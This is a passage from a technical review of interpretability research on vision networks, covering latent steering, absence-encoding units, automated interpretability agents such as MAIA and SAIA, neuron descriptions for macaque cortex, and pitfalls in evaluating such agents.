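| Clark's nutcracker | 15% | 31% | 26% |
| White-breasted nuthatch | 11% | 19% | 19% |
| Florida jay | 7% | Not listed | 12% |

The nutcracker was already in second place, so suppressing a latent for blue jays as a whole would also have made it the top prediction. The Florida jay, which is also blue, is better evidence. Its probability should have risen to about 12% if suppression had lowered only the blue jay's. Instead, it dropped off a list whose lowest entry was 10%. This fits a latent for blue feathers better than one for blue jays, but the difference is small and comes from one photograph.

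The team's other examples look just as convincing. Suppressing a latent for yellow feathers changed the prediction from tropical kingbird to grey kingbird, which lacks the yellow chest. Suppressing one for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method fails. The software also updates the predictions while the user moves a slider, so the user can easily stop at the setting that gives the expected answer.

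A quantitative test would suppress a preselected latent by a preset amount for every photograph in a test set. If the latent stands for blue feathers, the predicted probabilities of all blue species should fall, and those of red and brown species should fall only slightly. Suppressing randomly chosen latents by the same amount would show how much of the change could come from disturbing the network in any way. The test would also give a failure rate, which the examples lack.

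Strengthening a latent can also mislead because its effect on the answer may differ from what it detects. In one of saev's examples, strengthening a latent for pagodas and other traditional Asian buildings made the classifier call a sunflower a lotus. The documentation attributes this to the lotus's popularity in Asian cultures. The latent clearly affects the answer, but naming it after that effect would mislabel it as a lotus detector. Similarly, strengthening a sofa latent might make a network more likely to answer "cat".

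### Steering thousands of latents

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how many latents can change CLIP's output at all. They set one latent to a fixed high value in every patch of an image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted across a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A latent's score is high if the probability moves to a few words, and about 1/n if the probability is spread evenly over n words.

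Of 12,000 latents, 1,322 scored above 0.10, and about 100 of these moved all the probability to a single word. In a comparison using a quarter of the latents and a quarter of the neurons, latents could steer the output towards about 550 words and neurons towards about 50. Latents reached more words mostly because there were more of them, since a similar share of each, 10% to 15%, could steer the output.

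The score doesn't measure whether a latent steers the output towards the concept it detects. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent could score well by promoting two unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization". A whisker latent that moved the output to "broom" would also count as steerable. To test the whisker hypothesis, researchers would need to name the expected words first.

They also offer three explanations for latents with weak or diffuse effects. The latent may not matter to the output, the vocabulary may lack the right word, or the latent may usually act together with others, so raising it alone produces activations unlike any that normally occur in the network.

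Strong effects are also hard to interpret when the activations are unnatural. Real whiskers occupy a few patches beside a nose and a mouth, and no photograph shows them in every patch. Ablation can also produce unnatural activations. In the first example, removing a direction left one unit at −0.6, which is impossible after ReLU. If the network then misclassifies a cat, it may have needed the whiskers, or the unnatural value may have disrupted its other computations.

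One precaution is to use activations that the unit actually produced on another image instead of inventing them. A researcher could take two photographs of the same cat, one with its whiskers painted out, and copy only the whisker unit's activations from one to the other. If the cat score falls when the unit receives the whiskerless values and rises when the copying is reversed, a general breakdown of the network is a less likely explanation.

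When steering makes a network more accurate, damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. Joseph and colleagues suppressed latents for land and water backgrounds in a test where birds often appear in the wrong surroundings, and performance improved. This suggests that the model had been using the background.

### Units that respond to what is missing

A network can use the absence of whiskers as evidence, as well as their presence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive input from another source. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(floppy ears − 2 × slit pupils) responds to floppy ears as long as there are no slit pupils.

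A unit's strongest images won't reveal which concept suppresses it, because that concept is missing from all of them. Hesse and colleagues instead looked at the image patches with the lowest activations before ReLU. They then took the 100 images that activated each unit most, pasted a 48-pixel patch into a random corner, and measured the average activation in the final layer before the classifier.

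| Network | Nothing added | Random patch | Patch that activates the unit most | Patch that activates it least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches show how much of the fall in activation comes simply from pasting something into the picture. Pasting accounted for a small part of the fall in the two convolutional networks and a larger part in the vision transformer. Hesse and colleagues also tested the concepts that Mu and Andreas's formulas exclude with "NOT", and these lowered the activation no more than random patches did. A formula such as "dog AND NOT grass" therefore describes where a unit fires but doesn't show that grass suppresses it.

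In ResNet-50, units that mattered for one dog breed often responded to features of that breed and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. For example, one unit that mattered for Border collies was suppressed by patches showing Leonbergers. The evidence for this pattern is illustrated cases, not a count of how often it occurs.

A network's bias can also depend on a feature being absent. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. They discouraged one network from using the patch as evidence for "benign", but it still used the missing patch as evidence for "malignant". When they put patches beside malignant lesions, it recognised only 17% of them as malignant. Discouraging both uses raised this to 43%, while a network trained and tested without patches recognised 77%.

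Ablating a whisker unit can fail to show that the unit's inactivity contributes to a classification. Suppose a frog unit adds the activation of a green-skin unit and subtracts that of the whisker unit. In a photograph of a frog, the whisker unit is already at 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing, even though the absence of whiskers is part of why the network classifies the photograph as a frog. But if a cat on a lawn activates the green-skin unit at 4 and the whisker unit at 5, the frog unit stays at 0, and ablating the whisker unit raises it to 4. A researcher should therefore record how often the network misclassifies cats after the ablation and which classes it assigns them to. She can also copy the whisker unit's activations from a cat photograph into a frog photograph and see whether the frog score falls.

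## Can AI agents form and test these hypotheses?

Testing one unit properly can take a researcher days, and a large network has thousands of units. Much of the work is routine enough to hand to an AI agent, here a language model that can also look at images, run programs and use the results to decide what to try next. To find out what a unit responds to, an agent typically works through this loop:

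1. Retrieve the images that activate the unit most.

2. Write down several hypotheses.

3. Generate or edit images that should raise or lower the activation if a hypothesis is right.

4. Record the activations.

5. Drop or revise hypotheses, and return to step 3.

6. Stop and report a description.

For a possible whisker unit, an agent could run the earlier test set in stages, starting with the whiskered seal and the cat without whiskers, and trying the fan of lines on a cushion only if those rule out "cat's face". SIEVE, Ji and colleagues' method for checking labels against generated pictures, has no step 5, so it can reject a bad label but not improve it.

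### MAIA

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, the first full version of this loop for vision. MAIA runs on GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. It writes short Python programs that can fetch the 15 ImageNet photographs with the highest activations, generate pictures from text, and edit a photograph according to a written instruction. To guard against confirmation bias, it can also have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypotheses so far, describe what a set of images has in common.

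The researchers built 85 synthetic units to test MAIA on cases where the right answer was known. Each unit is a program that outputs its confidence that an image contains a given concept. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes, and some to either of two, such as trains or instruments. Others respond to a concept only when a second one is present, such as a dog with a leash. People saw the true description of a unit and two candidate descriptions, and picked the candidate that better matched the true one.

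| Comparison | First method preferred |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN, which describes the strongest images without experiments | 73% |
| MAIA against human experts with the same tools | 53% |
| Human experts against MILAN | 83% |

The experts described only a quarter of the units, about 21, so 53% is close to a tie. The experts also beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did. Synthetic units are easy cases because the researchers chose concepts that a segmentation model can find and that fit in a few words.

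For real units, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested how well labels predict activations on new pictures, using 100 units from each of three networks. MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three, and often about as well as the experts' labels. The researchers pooled the test pictures suggested by every method's labels. If a unit responds to both trains and dogs, the label "trains" therefore scores lower for missing the dogs only if another method's label mentions dogs.

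A more practical test used a network trained on computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 units and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 units was right on 83.7% of test pictures with switched backgrounds, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for a classifier using 22 random units. MAIA had no pictures with switched backgrounds to learn from, so its experiments helped to separate dogs from their surroundings.

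MAIA's tools often failed. The image editor sometimes left an object in place or removed the wrong one, and the image generator had trouble with requests such as a flagpole without a flag. "A cat without whiskers" is the same kind of request. The researchers told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, which for whiskers might mean "replace the whiskers with smooth fur", but some failures remained. Using a better image generator improved the labels.

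### SAIA, an agent that checks its own conclusion

MAIA stops once it reaches a conclusion. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) introduced SAIA, an agent that also tests its conclusion and can return to experimenting if the test fails. SAIA studies a classifier's output score rather than a hidden unit, and looks for attributes that affect the score. For example, a cat detector might give higher scores to cats in living rooms.

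SAIA first runs a loop like MAIA's. A separate language model then writes prompts for 20 new pictures of the target object, ten with the attribute that SAIA named and ten without it. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops. Otherwise it studies the pictures that contradicted the prediction and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In one run, it concluded that a classifier scored teddy bears higher in educational settings. The new pictures scored highest when a child was playing with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis.

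The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 kinds, including colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for the attribute:

score = s if the attribute is present, and (1 − α)s if it is not

Here s is the object detector's score and α sets the strength of the dependency. (The paper calls α itself the multiplier, but a higher α gives a stronger dependency only if the multiplier is 1 − α.) Suppose the planted attribute is a living room and a cat has s = 0.8. The cat scores 0.8 in a living room. In a garden, it scores 0.08 with α = 0.9 and 0.4 with α = 0.5, where the smaller drop makes the dependency harder to spot.

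Li and colleagues measured how often a conclusion correctly predicted whether a picture would get a high or a low score. SAIA's accuracy rose over the rounds and ended above that of a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model. SAIA also beat the best of ten such agents working independently, so more attempts alone did not explain its gain.

However, this measure favours SAIA, because SAIA keeps working until it scores well on a very similar one. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared each conclusion with the true description of the planted dependency. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's conclusion over those of the three alternatives in 59% to 62% of comparisons, which is a modest advantage.

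Ten more models had two planted attributes each. In five of them, both attributes had to be present, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five models, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. In the other five models, either attribute was enough. SAIA found both attributes in one of these, and the MAIA-style agent again found both in none. The researchers suspect that SAIA stops when it has found one attribute that works.

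The self-check can miss this error. Suppose SAIA studied the cat-and-car neuron and concluded "cats". Ten pictures of cats would activate the neuron, and ten pictures without cats would not, as long as none of them showed a car. All 20 predictions would be correct, so the half-right conclusion would pass. The label "cat's face" could pass for a neuron that only detects whiskers in the same way, because image generators draw nearly every cat's face with whiskers.

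Li and colleagues found a similar confound when testing a tie detector. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, which matched the dependency planted in the detector. They then varied the share of men in the pictures from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the dependency every time, though it needed more rounds when the generator drew men more often. When they made the generator return unrelated pictures for half of the requests, SAIA detected or worked around the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

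They also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, and checked the results on real photographs with and without the attribute.

| Target | Attribute SAIA named | Generated pictures, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
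| Biker (YOLOv8) | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference has the same sign in both kinds of picture, but the sizes differ. The classroom effect shrinks to 0.02 in real photographs, while the effect of the biker's pose grows fivefold. Real photographs of pedestrians on and off crosswalks may also differ in other ways, such as how large the people appear.

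### Cheaper loops

A ten-round run of SAIA costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. Most runs stop after two to four rounds. At that rate, examining all 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1 would cost $6,000 to $12,000 and take one GPU 140 to 560 days. It makes more sense to find candidates with a quick method first and give only those to an agent.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *AnyBottle*, published in October. They start with the thousands of latents in a sparse autoencoder and pick the few needed to reproduce a classifier's answers. In each round they look at the images where the current selection does worst, and add a latent that is active in regions the classifier uses but the selection doesn't cover. This leaves a few dozen latents, few enough for a MAIA-style agent to name. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, partly because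 a correctly named latent may detect a background that the classifier shouldn't be using. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent for language models that tries to save effort in another way, by storing strategies that worked on one latent and reusing them on the next.

A simpler loop also takes less compute. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) use a small language model whose only tool is an image generator. The language model reads a list of concepts with their scores and proposes a new one. The generator then makes five images of that concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best three. One unit first labeled "pool table" responded more strongly to weightlifting.

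For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.97 on the CoSy test, compared with 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. But CoSy scores labels using generated pictures, and LINE chooses the label whose generated pictures activate the unit most, so the test rewards what the method already maximises. The correlation between a unit's activations and how well its label fitted each image was only about 0.08. LINE also tends towards narrow labels, because a broader concept is chosen only if its pictures activate the unit more.

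### Describing a monkey's neurons in words

Similar methods can describe brain cells. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, May 2026) studied 438 cells in V1, the first visual area of the macaque cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. It used "digital twins", networks trained to predict how each recorded cell responds to an image.

The twins predicted each cell's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the 15 images with the strongest predicted responses and the 15 with the weakest, then summarised what each set had in common. The researchers had the language model compare captions because models compare texts more reliably than many images at once. Chiaburu and colleagues also used captions for their score. An image generator drew new pictures from the summaries. The researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled these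 pictures to suit each cell, and the twin predicted the response. They adjusted random photographs in the same way.

| Area and prediction | Threshold among natural images | Cells reaching it with described pictures | With random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, strong response | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, strong response | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, weak response | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
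| V1, strong response | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, strong response | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, weak response | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Descriptions of V1 cells were mostly about edges, their orientation and how fine the patterns were, as decades of recordings would suggest. V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture. One V4 cell seemed to respond most strongly to a round, glossy, eye-like form with a bright highlight.

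The comparison with random photographs shows that the descriptions contain information about the cells' predicted responses, but the thresholds are lenient. The top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000 images, and a cell counted as a success if its best picture reached that range. A description that was too narrow could easily pass.

Lad and colleagues tested the descriptions only against the twins and did not show any of the new pictures to a monkey, whereas Ding and colleagues had confirmed their network's predictions in live mice. The macaque study kept only cells whose twins predicted held-out recordings reasonably well, which left 84% of the recorded V1 cells and 52% of the V4 cells. The captioning model, the image generator and the V4 twin had probably all learned from similar photographs, so their outputs may agree on things that don't matter to the cell. The method also runs only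 once per cell and doesn't revise anything. For the researchers, the next step is an agent that experiments on the twin and passes on its best predictions for testing in animals.

### Discovery or recall?

An agent can report the right answer without having discovered it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in language models, not vision models, in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what the parts of known circuits do. On six tasks from published papers, its explanations matched the human experts' fairly well.

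But when the researchers asked Claude about one of the circuits, it listed the parts and their functions from memory. For another circuit, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one without running an experiment. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part, yet it did no better overall than Claude did when given a fixed set of results in a single request.

To test whether the agent used the experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results for the memorised circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially when more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent filled in missing information from memory or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

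InceptionV1 poses the same risk in vision. Well-known articles describe its curve and dog-head detectors, so an agent that finds them again has proved little. A researcher could run the agent twice on a candidate whisker unit, once normally and once with the activations shuffled among the images. If the agent answers "whiskers" both times, the answer didn't come from the unit's activations.

An agent can't have memorised a dependency that was planted for the test, but it can still guess it. SAIA did worse on models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons on men, than on models with stereotypical ones. Li and colleagues think the language model's priors narrowed the hypotheses it explored. Whiskers are an obvious guess for a cat, so an agent may settle on them too soon.

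### Who marks the answers?

The human descriptions used to grade an agent can also be wrong. One part of a circuit had the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the preceding token (a word or word fragment). When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the preceding token received the most attention in only 42% of cases, yet an agent would have lost marks for rejecting the label.

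One proposed test needs no human labels. If an agent is right that two parts do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The experts' groupings did better than random ones on this test, and the agent's usually fell in between. The equivalent in a vision network might be to swap two units that an agent had labelled "whiskers pointing left", including their connections to the next layer. The test could show that the units are interchangeable, but not that either one detects whiskers.

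Paid raters also make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that online workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when asked whether an image contained a concept. As with the hand-labelled curves, such errors matter most for rare concepts, where wrong labels can outnumber correct ones. The researchers therefore combined several ratings per image, accounting for the error rate, and concentrated on the images that most affected the result.

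They then compared labelling methods by how well each label correlated with a unit's activations across all images, not just those that activated it most strongly. Linear Explanations scored best, ahead of the methods based on language models, including MAIA. It describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" and runs no experiments. This measure favours a weighted sum fitted to a whole image collection over MAIA's approach, which begins with the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly. An agent could instead start from such a sum and run experiments to find out whether "cat" stands for the face, the fur or the whiskers.

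Chenhao Tan argued in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that reviewing and trusting agents' results is now harder than getting agents to run experiments. He is developing a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings hold more widely. A reviewer would also want to see the hypotheses the agent dropped and the pictures it ignored, because a description can look well supported when the report includes only successful tests.
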